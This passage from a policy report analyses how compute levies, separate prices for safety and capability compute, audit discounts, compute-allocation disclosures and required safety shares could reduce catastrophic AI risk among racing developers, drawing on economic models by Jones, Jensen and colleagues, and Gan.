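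His main scenario assumes that spending is more effective. The initial risk is 1 percent, and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP in each of those years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

Jones doesn't claim to know these values, so he ran 10 million simulations with values chosen at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable fraction from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied how well spending works and how soon the danger arrives. In the baseline, people care only about those already alive. He then tried two variations.

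| | Average best spending, share of GDP | Runs in which spending nothing is best | Runs in which at least 1% of GDP is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish baseline | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Some concern for future generations | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Initial risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The best amount to spend is zero in a third of the baseline runs, where the risk is low or money does little to reduce it. With the main scenario's values, Jones's equations imply that a society should spend nothing if spending a full year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable risk (a new calculation). The 8.1 percent average therefore depends heavily on the range he chose for how well spending works, which isn't based on data on safety research. In slides for a July 2025 talk, Jones lists the evidence on effectiveness among his open questions. The slides also combine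 a tenth of the paper's risk with ten times its cautious value for the effect of spending, which again gives 1.8 percent.

No compute levy could raise 8.1 percent of GDP. For the United States, that is about $2.3 trillion a year, more than three times the $700 billion that the largest cloud companies are spending on data centres. But a small levy could still pay for a lot of safety research by present standards. One percent of $700 billion is $7 billion a year, about nine times what Anthropic seems to have been spending on safety compute in the first half of 2026.

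Even if theta is low, the benefit of the research could outweigh the direct harm of the levy. In Jensen and colleagues' equations, with alpha, beta and theta all at 0.5, a 1 percent levy leaves developers as safe as before if the research raises A, the productivity of safety work, by 0.25 percent. A 20 percent levy needs a rise of about 5 percent. Any larger rise is a net gain in safety, accounting for how developers change their spending. This assumes that developers can use the results. The benefit would be smaller if the research also made capability work more productive.

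The government also has to spend the money on safety. Virginia's levy will fund core state services, and the Senate staff's priority is helping people whom AI harms economically. Faivre and Cen suggest using AI taxes to pay for oversight, which needs expertise that governments struggle to afford. They add that Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while many other kinds of regulation need a larger one.

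Governments don't need a compute levy to fund safety research, however. They could pay for it out of general taxation, and if theta is low, that would be safer, because it wouldn't raise the price of developers' own safety work. Gordon and Patel think better taxation of income from capital would probably do more for public finances than a new tax on AI. So the reason for a levy on compute in particular has to be its effect on developers' behaviour.

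## Charging different prices for safety and capability compute

A levy on all compute discourages safety work along with capability work. A government could instead make only capability compute more expensive, or only safety compute cheaper. Jensen and colleagues assume developers pay the same price for both uses, but their equations are easy to extend to two prices. The extension and all the calculations from their equations in this section are new to this report.

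### Two prices in the model

Let rs be the price of a unit of safety compute and rp the price of a unit of capability compute. Two identical developers still follow the spending conditions derived earlier, because neither condition contains a price. The prices matter only when the developers turn their safety spending Ms and capability spending Mp into quantities of compute. Their safety odds are then

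s = (A/B^θ)·rs^(−α)·rp^(θβ)·Ms^α·Mp^(−θβ).

As before, developers also adjust their spending when s changes, so D measures how much these reactions dampen the effect of a price change. A 1 percent rise in rs changes s by −α/D percent, and a 1 percent rise in rp changes it by θβ/D percent.

D is positive whenever the equilibrium is stable. Cheaper safety compute then always makes developers safer, and more expensive capability compute makes them safer whenever theta is above zero. With a single price, these two effects oppose each other, so Claim 1 requires theta to exceed alpha/beta. That condition is unnecessary with separate prices. The same reasoning applies to any number of identical developers, and to the case where only the winner can cause a disaster.

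The table below starts from the earlier example in which theta, alpha, beta and the disaster cost d are all 0.5. Compute is per developer, and payoffs are fractions of the prize.

| | Starting point | Both prices double | Only the capability price doubles | Only the safety price halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate safety (σ) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Chance of disaster | 19.0% | 21.0% | 17.2% | 15.5% |
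| Safety compute | 0.0405 | 0.0220 | 0.0372 | 0.0681 |
| Capability compute | 0.0810 | 0.0384 | 0.0425 | 0.0886 |
| Each developer's payoff | 0.189 | 0.169 | 0.206 | 0.223 |

When only the price of capability compute doubles, developers buy 48 percent less of it. They also buy 8 percent less safety compute, because weaker systems leave less danger to remove. When the price of safety compute halves, they buy 68 percent more of it. They also buy 9 percent more capability compute, because the prize is more secure and so worth more effort.

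The developers are better off with the higher capability price, even after paying it. Each spends about as much on capability as before and gets roughly half the compute, but so does its rival, so neither falls behind and a disaster is less likely. Two identical developers should welcome such a charge, but a real developer would not if it expected its rivals to evade the charge more successfully.

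The burden exponent (θβ/α) determines which price has more effect. It is 0.5 in this example, so a 1 percent cut in the safety price lowers the chance of disaster twice as much as a 1 percent rise in the capability price. If theta is 2, the exponent is also 2, and the capability price has more effect. Doubling the capability price then lowers the chance of disaster from 19 to 16.5 percent, while halving the safety price lowers it only to 17.8 percent. A government that didn't know theta could still reduce the risk by cutting the safety price and raising the capability price.

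It might even be able to do so without spending anything. With a theta of 0.5, doubling the capability price and halving the safety price together reduce the chance of disaster to 13.9 percent. If the whole increase in the capability price comes from a levy, the levy raises about 4.6 percent of the prize from each developer, while the safety discount costs about 3.1 percent.

### Exemptions and free compute

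Some people who are wary of slowing AI down also support similar incentives. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose encouraging companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safer activities, but only once automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk.

The simplest way to charge different prices is a compute levy that exempts safety work. If developers bear the full cost of a 20 percent levy with this exemption, the chance of disaster falls from 19 to about 18.5 percent, whether theta is 0.5 or 2. Without the exemption, the same levy raises the chance of disaster to 19.5 percent when theta is 0.5.

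A company that sells chips can't know what the buyer will use them for. A government could therefore charge the levy on every advanced chip and later refund it for the hours that an auditor confirms were spent on safety work. A developer would have to open its records to get the refund, and it would already have paid the levy on the chips in any data centre it hid from the auditor. However, the levy wouldn't cover chips that developers bought before it began.

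Free compute for safety research may not improve safety if it goes to the developers themselves. In the starting example, each developer uses 0.0405 units of safety compute. If a government gives a developer 0.02 units, the developer buys only the remaining 0.0205 and ends up exactly as safe as before. Unlike a discount, the grant saves the developer money without changing what one more hour of safety work costs.

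A grant of safety compute changes a developer's behaviour only if it is larger than the amount the developer would have used anyway. Giving each developer 0.06 units that it can use only for safety lowers the chance of disaster to about 16.3 percent and costs 6 percent of the prize per developer. Halving the price of safety compute lowers the chance to 15.5 percent and costs 3.4 percent, because developers pay the other half themselves.

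Grants make more sense for university groups and non-profit organisations, which may not be able to afford compute at all. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes letting companies meet part of a safety requirement by donating compute to outside safety organisations. These organisations aren't competing to build AI systems, so they gain less from passing off capability work as safety work. In the model, their useful results raise A, the productivity of safety work, for every developer that can apply them.

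### A discount for passing an audit

In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen calls a discount for developers that pass a safety audit "probably much better" than changing prices alone. The full paper leaves the design of such a contract to future work, but its equations can suggest the possible effect.

Suppose a cloud company offers 10 percent off all compute, including capability compute, to any developer whose safety odds are at least 12 to 1. Without the offer, the developers in the example would choose odds of 9 to 1. Each developer does better by accepting the offer, whether or not its rival accepts. If the rival accepts, a developer expects a payoff of 0.213 from accepting and 0.208 from refusing. If the rival refuses, the figures are 0.193 and 0.189.

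With both developers at 12 to 1, the chance of disaster falls to 14.8 percent. The audit discount costs about 1.5 percent of the prize per developer. Halving the price of safety compute costs more than twice as much and reduces the risk slightly less. The audit discount is so effective because a developer that falls short loses all of it, whereas a developer offered a lower price for safety hours can still decide how many to buy.

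However, the auditor would have to distinguish a 92 percent chance of causing no disaster from a 90 percent chance, and nobody can measure the risk of an unprecedented event that precisely. A real audit would have to check things an auditor can observe, such as whether the developer has tested for certain dangers or monitors its AI agents. Developers would then have a reason to do whatever the auditor checks, even if other work would make their systems safer.

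An audit discount, however, doesn't require anyone to sort computing hours into safety and capability. The choice between an audit discount and separate prices therefore depends partly on whether it is easier to judge how safe a system is or what each hour of computing was for.

### When taxes overregulate

A levy on capability compute penalises dangerous work, and a discount on safety compute rewards careful work. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Santos, 2021) studies taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, both reduce risk under certain conditions, but only the taxes can lead to overregulation, in which society gives up more innovation than it should.

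A tax can do this when the extra danger is small compared with the benefits of speed. Suppose a fast project brings society benefits worth 100 but has a 2 percent chance of an accident that does 500 in harm. Its expected value is 90. A slower version avoids the accident but brings benefits of only 70, so a tax that makes the developer choose it lowers the expected value to society by 20. If the chance of an accident were 10 percent, the fast project would be worth 50, and the same tax would raise the expected value by 20.

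A subsidy can avoid some of this loss if it helps careful developers without slowing anyone down. In the two-price calculations, doubling the capability price lowers each developer's capability by 28 percent, while halving the safety price raises it by 5 percent. If society needs AI soon, for example to develop medicines, that is an argument for the safety discount, which is also more effective when theta is 0.5.

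Jensen and colleagues object that the 2021 analysis leaves out competition between countries, which tempts governments to regulate too little. This temptation is less of a problem for a safety discount than for a levy, because a discount doesn't hold back a country's own developers. But taxpayers have to pay for the discount unless revenue from a levy covers it.

### Calling capability work safety work

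Exempting safety compute from a levy, or discounting it, gives developers a reason to describe capability work as safety work. If a chip-hour costs $4 for capability work and $2 for safety work, each relabelled hour saves $2. If auditors catch one relabelled hour in twenty, relabelling loses money on average only when the penalty for each caught hour is more than $38, on top of repaying the $2.

If developers relabel all their capability work as safety work, a levy that exempts safety raises no money and changes nothing, while a safety discount becomes a discount on all compute, so the condition in Claim 1 applies again. With a theta of 2, halving both prices raises the chance of disaster from 19 to 20 percent. With the same theta, the half-price safety discount stops helping once developers get it for about 59 percent of their capability hours. With a theta of 0.5, even complete relabelling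 leaves the world somewhat safer than it would be without the discount, though at a much higher cost.

An honest developer would pay more than a dishonest one for the same work. Fist and colleagues require that any policy not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories, and a levy that only honest developers paid would fail that requirement.

Strict rules reduce relabelling, but they also cause some real safety work to be charged the capability price. If a government doubles the capability price and theta is 0.5, the charge does more harm than good once it also applies to about 41 percent of safety hours. If theta is 2 instead, the charge helps even if it applies to all safety work.

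This matters for a definition that Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose for limiting capability research. They want experts to agree on how to classify most work, and they want the limit to slow AI progress even if companies reframe what they do. They note that a rule counting everything as capability work would meet these aims, but they allow exceptions so that companies can use compute for safety and give outsiders access to their models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability work than let capability work escape the limit.

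That preference for strictness suits a cap on capability research better than a levy. Under a cap, wrongly counting safety work as capability work may stop a useful safety project, but it also slows the race. Under a levy, the same mistake raises the price of safety work, and if every hour of compute counts as capability work, the scheme becomes a levy on all compute.

### Safety work that raises capability

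Some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes systems both safer and more capable, so it doesn't fit either label. Even if buyers describe this work honestly, that doesn't settle which price they should pay for the compute.

AI Futures Project accounts for this spillover in its forecasts with a rough assumption that if companies used 25 percent of their compute for safety research, capability would advance as if they had put another 5 percent into capability research. At that rate, an hour of safety work would do as much for capability as 12 minutes of capability work.

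In the equations of Jensen and colleagues, 1 percent more safety compute raises the safety odds by 0.5 percent when alpha is 0.5. With a spillover of one fifth and the starting amounts of compute from the earlier examples, the gain falls to 0.48 percent if theta is 0.5 and to 0.21 percent if theta is 2. Cheaper safety compute still helps in both cases, but when theta is 2, the extra capability from the spillover cancels more than half of the direct benefit.

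Dean and Larsen would count such mixed work as capability compute. Their rule removes an easy excuse for relabelling capability work as safety work. But a levy based on this rule would charge the full capability price for work that mostly improves safety if it also had some effect on capability. Basing the charge on the size of that effect might be fairer, but someone would have to estimate it for thousands of projects.

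AI Futures Project describes a way to avoid detailed classification. Companies would publish the code and results of the computing they claim as safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing for capability research would pay the whole cost and share what it learned with its competitors. The auditor would mainly check that the company had published the work, rather than decide what it was for.

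A government could attach the same publication requirement to a safety discount. This would remove the competitive advantage of labelling capability research as safety work, but the research would still be dangerous because publishing it would let every developer build stronger systems. Publication can also make the safety research worse. AI Futures Project points out that a company may keep its best code and algorithms out of experiments it has to publish, which would make the results less relevant to its real systems. The group would let companies withhold certain code, such as code that reveals how a model is built, and let auditors approve further exceptions.

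### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

Charging separate prices requires a record of how much compute each developer uses for safety and for capabilities. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a detailed system for keeping such a record, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. They designed it for slowing AI development, but a tax authority would need much the same information to set prices.

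A company would log every job run on its chips, with the number of chip-hours and the type of work. The four types are research and development, running models for customers, running models for the company's own use, and monitoring. The other details it logs would depend on the type. For a research job, the company would record who owns it, what kind of chip it uses, when it runs, and its code and data. The log would also link the job to any other jobs it starts and to any AI agent that started it, so that an auditor can follow a chain of automated work.

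For a model in use, the log records which model ran, which account used it, and how many tokens it processed. It includes the text of the exchange unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it. It also records whether the company later uses the output for training, because compute sold to a customer could otherwise contribute to capability research without being recorded as such.

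Because newer chips do more work in an hour, the company converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability work and other work. The company also estimates how much compute is idle, for example because chips are broken or newly installed. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition of capability work. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't use the remaining research compute to advance capability substantially. The boundary would matter more to a tax authority, because developers would have money at stake in every borderline case.

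The public report would give the resulting shares, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company doesn't count as capability work, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in this category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time. If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would be 45 percent. Somebody would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

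An independent auditor would verify the report. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides this job into two tasks. The auditor must check that the compute it can see matches the company's claims, and that there is none it can't see. Lifland would like governments to support the auditors. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move the reports to financial disclosures or another channel where misreporting has serious legal consequences.

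### How much error could a price system tolerate?

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic system could reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to evade it. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. This figure is their estimate for a proposed system, not an observed error rate, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

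If the figure means that 6 percent of capability hours escape the capability price, a levy that doubled that price would still have about 96 percent of its intended effect on the safety odds. A discount on safety compute would waste much more money. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical developer uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 4 percent for other research, so the mislabelled hours would make up almost 4 percent of all compute, and nearly half of the discounted hours would be capability work.

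The main weaknesses are hidden computing, outsourced work, and misleading descriptions of a project's purpose. Dean and Larsen add that executives may deceive the auditor, or staff may hide work from the executives. They expect legal liability to help, since a chief executive who must sign the report will want to know it is true.

Several of these problems involve details that totals don't show. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that verifying aggregate figures, such as the fraction of compute used for training, would probably not be enough for agreements between rival countries. An auditor who needs more than totals has to look at code, data and experiments, which are a developer's most valuable secrets.

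Arms control negotiators faced a similar trade-off. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more opportunity for espionage. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement is less threatening than a rival government's inspectors, so a domestic levy should be easier to verify than a treaty. But a developer would still have to weigh the safety discount against the risk of a leak, and might prefer to pay full price for its most important research.

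## Requiring a share of compute for safety

A government could require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety, instead of changing its price with a levy or discount and letting them decide how to divide it. If the minimum were 25 percent, the developer in the first example, which uses 5 million of its 50 million chip-hours for safety, would have to move another 7.5 million to safety work at its own expense. The government would still need audited compute accounts, which Lifland considers necessary for nearly every proposal to slow AI development.

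Jensen and colleagues didn't study a required share, so the figures here are new calculations from their equations. In the two races described earlier, each developer uses 6 percent of its research compute for safety. If alpha equals beta, requiring 25 percent instead lowers the chance of disaster from 3.1 percent to 1.4 percent. If alpha is only about an eighth of beta, the same requirement lowers it only from 19 percent to 17 percent. Developers buy about as much compute as before in both cases, so most of the extra safety compute comes out of capability work.

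A requirement can also make a price rise more effective at preventing disaster. In the earlier example with a theta of 2, doubling the price of compute lowers the chance of disaster only to 17.8 percent. If a rule kept developers from cutting their safety share below its original two thirds, the same price rise would lower the chance to 15.2 percent. With a theta of 0.5, the rule would make no difference, because developers raise their safety share when the price doubles.

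### Where the proposed percentages come from

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan. A budget covers salaries as well as chips, so a company could meet this target partly by hiring people. If a developer used 70 percent of its compute for research and applied the rule to that compute alone, safety would get about 23 percent of its total compute. Anthropic's safety share in 2026 was roughly 4 percent on the same basis.

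ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes a share that takes effect at a stated level of capability and rises afterwards. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. ptd, who writes under a pseudonym, puts GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time, at 169. An AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work would score about 210, according to an estimate that ptd cites.

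The 25 percent comes from nuclear power. ptd cites figures suggesting that safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost, and takes the midpoint. The score of 205 seems to come from comparing the Chernobyl disaster with the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. ptd puts the cost of Chernobyl at $700 billion and the cost of the theft at $3 billion to $6 billion, and assumes that danger doubles with every five points. Going from 169 to 205 adds 36 points, or about seven doublings, which would bring the damage to between $440 billion and $880 billion. ptd admits that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate.

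The nuclear analogy is weak even if the figures are right. Someone building a nuclear plant pays for equipment with a known purpose, such as a containment building and backup cooling, and the percentage is whatever that equipment costs. Nobody has a comparable list for advanced AI. A quarter of a developer's compute could be far more than it needs or far too little, and we can't learn which from nuclear engineering. ptd doesn't claim that 25 percent is enough, and calls it "a bad joke" compared with stricter plans. ptd's aim is a commitment that companies might accept and that would set a precedent for more.

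AI Futures Project also proposes 25 percent for safety, but would require at least 70 percent of compute to serve outside customers, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies secretly spent all of it on capability research, and raise it once the requirement seemed to be producing real safety work.

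Requirements that AI companies devote a share of their compute to safety are so far only proposals. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent was voluntary, and the company reportedly didn't keep it. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls and audits, but Gan notes that it sets no amount of compute for safety.

### Who gives up the compute?

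Requiring developers to use 25 percent of their compute for safety doesn't by itself determine what they will cut. A company afraid of losing the race would serve fewer customers to protect its capability research, while one that needed revenue might cut the research instead. AI Futures Project removes this choice by guaranteeing customers 70 percent of compute. In an example from Dean and Larsen, capability research falls from about two thirds of compute to 20 percent, and customers get 51 percent.

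Gan compares the two sources of safety compute in a model of a single laboratory. The laboratory starts with 50 percent of its compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. At these shares, it takes 18 months to complete the scenario mentioned earlier, from automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts. Gan calls the end point the finished frontier because capability then stops rising and the laboratory no longer needs compute for capability research.

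The danger in any month is

[h + k × (capability gained that month)] × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use for a month, and k is the danger of each further gain in capability. Both rise as systems get stronger. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces every later danger by the same percentage. As in Gan's model of competing laboratories, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling it requires four times the share. With a 5 percent share, the growth of knowledge halves the danger every eight months, and with a share of about 15 percent, every six.

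If the compute for safety comes from customers, they get less service in the meantime, but each new capability still arrives on its original date. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Halving the research share delays the finish by only about four months, because research speed depends on the square root of compute and the laboratory's stock keeps growing. The delay again brings both more safety knowledge and longer exposure to danger, and in the baseline the extra knowledge has the larger effect. Moving a percentage point of compute to safety from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than moving it from customers.

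However, the delay makes customers wait longer both for better models and for the compute that capability research releases at the finish. Gan therefore compares how much danger is removed by taking compute from each source, per unit of service that customers lose. If customers can use all of the released compute, they get 95 percent of the total at the finish. Delay then loses them a lot of service, and taking compute from customers removes about a third more danger for the same loss. If their share stays at 45 percent, taking compute from capability research has an advantage of about the same size. Taking it from customers removes more danger for the same loss if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of compute after the finish.

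It isn't clear which side of that line a real laboratory would fall on. Anthropic is short of compute and describes what it has as "a single, fungible pool" in its prospectus, which suggests that customers could use whatever became available. But, as Gan points out, Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that equipment it has leased or dedicated to one purpose may not suit its later needs. A laboratory might also never consider its frontier finished, in which case capability research would release no compute.

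### Assumptions that reverse the answer

The 63.5 percent threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the 18 months, one source is cheaper at the values in the following table, no matter how much compute customers can use afterwards.

| Assumption | Baseline | Capability research is cheaper | Customers are cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research share of compute | 50% | Above 64% | Below 42% |
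| Slowdown when research compute is halved | 29% | Below about 19% | Above about 45% |
| Power of compute that gives its value to customers | 1/2 | 1/4, for example | 3/4, for example |

The research share matters because a laboratory that already does a lot of research loses less time for each percentage point it gives up. In Gan's view, Anthropic's accounts point to capability research as the source of compute for safety, since at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. Not all of that was research, so the true research share could be below the 64 percent threshold. In 2025 the figure was at least 62 percent, just below that threshold.

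The last row describes how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers. With a power of 1/2, four times as much compute is worth twice as much to them. With a power of 1/4, it is worth only 1.41 times as much, and each cut from an already small amount of compute does more harm. Gan cites estimates of how token purchases respond to price. These imply an even lower power, which favours taking the compute from research. But the estimates cover only short-run responses, and customers may find more uses for cheap tokens over several years.

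How well safety research works also affects where the compute should come from. If nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, it should always come from capability research, since extra safety compute achieves little and extra time achieves a lot. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as in the baseline, the longer exposure outweighs the extra learning, and customers are the better source even if they could never use more compute later. The length of the race hardly matters, since the line stays between 60 and 64 percent whether the laboratory takes 9, 18 or 36 months.

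A larger sacrifice shifts the burden towards capability research, because losing more compute hurts customers badly when they have little left. Once customers have given up about 30 percent of their services, capability research becomes the cheaper source of further safety compute, even if customers could use everything that research releases at the finish.

### Spending early

A constant safety share of 14.8 percent reduces customers' services by 11.5 percent and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute at the start and less later lowers the probability to 51 percent for the same loss of service. The last two rows of the table, which apply the proposed 25 percent, are new calculations from Gan's formulas. In every row, all the extra safety compute comes from compute that would otherwise serve customers.

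| Safety share of all compute | Services that customers lose | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | None | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 11.5% | 58% |
| 26% for the first 12 months, then 5% | 11.5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 11.5% | 51% |
| 25% throughout | 25% | 46% |
| 5% at first, 25% once capability is halfway to the finish | 9% | 72% |

Early spending does better partly because each discovery reduces the danger in every month that follows, so one made in the last month achieves almost nothing. Timing also matters because better models speed up research. In this scenario, the laboratory needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability gain and only 3 for the second half, and three quarters of the danger falls in those 3 months. A safety requirement that begins halfway through the capability gain therefore leaves researchers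 very little time to learn anything useful.

Customers also lose less if they give up compute early. By the end, the laboratory's compute has grown eightfold, and Gan assumes that its models are ten times as good. Under the square-root rule, the same percentage of compute is then worth about nine times as much to customers as it was at the start.

Both 25 percent proposals instead delay the full requirement. AI Futures Project would start near 5 percent and move up, because a regulator needs to test its auditing. Under ptd's proposal, the requirement would apply in full only five points before AI that outperforms top experts, because companies accept distant promises more easily than immediate ones. If Gan's model is roughly right, though, waiting gives up most of the benefit.

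A serious objection to spending early comes from AI Futures Project, which argues that time late in the process is worth more because smarter AI systems can help with alignment. Its argument is about when to slow capability research, but it applies to safety spending too, since an hour of safety work might achieve far more once capable AI can do it. Gan finds that the safety share can rise relative to the customers' share only if a month of safety work becomes more than 3.2 times as productive by the finish. The threefold rise Gan tests is just too small. The baseline assumes that better models make capability research ten times faster but safety work no more productive, which seems odd. The experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents outperformed researchers' ideas within hours, suggest that safety work can benefit too.

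The model also makes safety learning depend on the share of compute rather than the amount. The laboratory learns as much from a 10 percent share at the start as it does 18 months later, when that share is eight times as many chips. If the part of learning that needs compute grew with the square root of the amount, the growth of the laboratory's compute would no longer favour early spending, though the other reasons for spending early would remain.

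### The judgments behind the numbers

AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent figure "for the sake of example", not as an estimate from data, and said it was highly uncertain. It also supposed that careful regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan interprets this reduction as the effect of pausing for 12 months at the start, and uses it to calculate how quickly safety research reduces danger. The model's assumption that safety research is quite productive therefore comes from an illustrative guess about a different policy.

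Gan also runs the scenario with an initial risk of 25 percent, which the schedule that spends early lowers to 14 percent. In both versions, the danger added up over the 18 months falls by nearly half, but a catastrophe that is very likely to begin with remains likely even after the danger is halved.

The results are much more fragile if the danger continues after the frontier is finished. The baseline assumes the danger ends then, for example because a very capable AI that people still control helps to align its successors. In a variant where it continues, the constant 14.8 percent share leaves the probability of catastrophe at about 99 percent. Continuing danger hardly changes which source of compute is cheaper, but it would make a temporary safety requirement far from sufficient.

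A regulator might have to set the share before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan finds that this uncertainty matters little as long as safety work doesn't also advance capability. In the ten variants where it doesn't, the best constant rule chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best informed choice. If safety work does advance capability, a rule chosen in advance can fall almost 6 points short. Capability then arrives sooner and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew this would have demanded more safety work for the same sacrifice. The regulator could therefore gain more from finding out how much a developer's safety research advances capability than from a better estimate of how productive that research is.

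Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked all the output. The model represents a rival laboratory only as a deadline, so the rival can't react, and the amount of compute the modeled laboratory owns doesn't depend on the rule. The model therefore can't show whether a laboratory that had to give a quarter of its compute to safety would buy more chips to make up for the loss, or fewer because each chip had become less profitable. In the equations of Jensen and colleagues, developers can buy as much compute as they like, and total compute rises by at most 5 percent in the two races with a 6 percent share.

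## Prices and safety shares compared with limits on speed

When a government makes racing developers spend more on safety, they may respond by racing faster. In Gan's model, three competing laboratories each start with 50 percent of their compute in capability research and 5 percent in safety research, and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If every laboratory had to use 25 percent for safety and left capability research unchanged, the chance would fall to 46 percent, as it does for the single laboratory. But because development has become less dangerous, they raise capability research to 75 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe then falls only to 53.6 percent, which is about a quarter less improvement.

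Setting the same research share for all three laboratories does far better. If they adopt the share that maximises their joint payoff, the chance of catastrophe is 5.8 percent with the original safety share and 4.1 percent with a 25 percent safety share. But this rule nearly bans capability research. At the original safety share, it cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of compute and lengthens the race from 18 months to 69. If the rule is allowed to delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

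### Why the laboratories race

Progress, danger and safety learning follow the same equations as in Gan's model of a single laboratory. Each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole race. If no catastrophe happens, each laboratory is worth 1, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3. Arriving early makes a laboratory more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds against that rival by 2.5.

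If the three laboratories are level and one finishes a month later, its chance of winning would fall from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, which would lower its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. Receiving the money a month later would lower the payoff by another 0.25 percent. The laboratory therefore slows down only if its delay lowers the cumulative danger (the monthly risks added together) by at least 2.75 percentage points. Since it causes a third of the danger, a month's delay by all three would have to lower the total by about 8.3 points.

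If all three laboratories follow the same rule, none falls behind and each benefits from the others' caution. A month of delay is then worthwhile even if it lowers the total danger by only 0.25 points.

The difference comes from competition for the prize and from the externality, since each laboratory ignores the protection its caution gives the other two. Capability research keeps its 50 percent share of compute only when both are present. If speed no longer affected who won, the laboratories would put 0.33 percent of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. If they still competed but each counted the full danger of its own research, the research share would be 3.1 percent and the chance of catastrophe would be 33 percent.

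A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less. If one laboratory adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals slow only to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

Gan also describes a way to slow the race without limiting research. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have reason to choose the coordinated pace. But real companies would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

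### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan assumes that racing laboratories use half their compute for capability research, and sets how decisive the contest is to produce that share. The contest's large role therefore follows partly from this assumption. If the contest is half as decisive, the laboratories use 8 percent of their compute for capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. If it is twice as decisive, they use 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81 percent.

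There is much less to gain from a common rule if the starting danger is 25 percent instead of 75. The rule then lowers the danger to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains less of the gap between racing and coordination. The contest's share of that gap depends on which force Gan removes first, but the average over both orders falls from 65 to 44 percent.

The model can't reproduce the assumed race if the starting danger is below about 12 percent, because laboratories would then use more than half their compute for capability research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent, although these are not for a race at full speed.

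The model also fails to fit if the race takes less than about 13 months. When the same danger falls within fewer months, each extra month of exposure adds more danger. In the 18-month race, a month's delay removes 10.8 points of cumulative danger through extra safety knowledge and adds 2.6 through longer exposure. In a 9-month race, it removes 11.0 and adds 6.4. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the laboratories down.

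Another weakness is that customers don't affect the laboratories' payoffs. With a 25 percent safety share, the racing laboratories put everything else into capability research and serve no customers. Companies that need revenue would still serve some, so Gan may overstate how much they would speed up.

### When companies slow down without a government

Gan's laboratories choose a speed once and keep it, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* watch each other and can change speed at any time. A disaster can happen only while one of the firms is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

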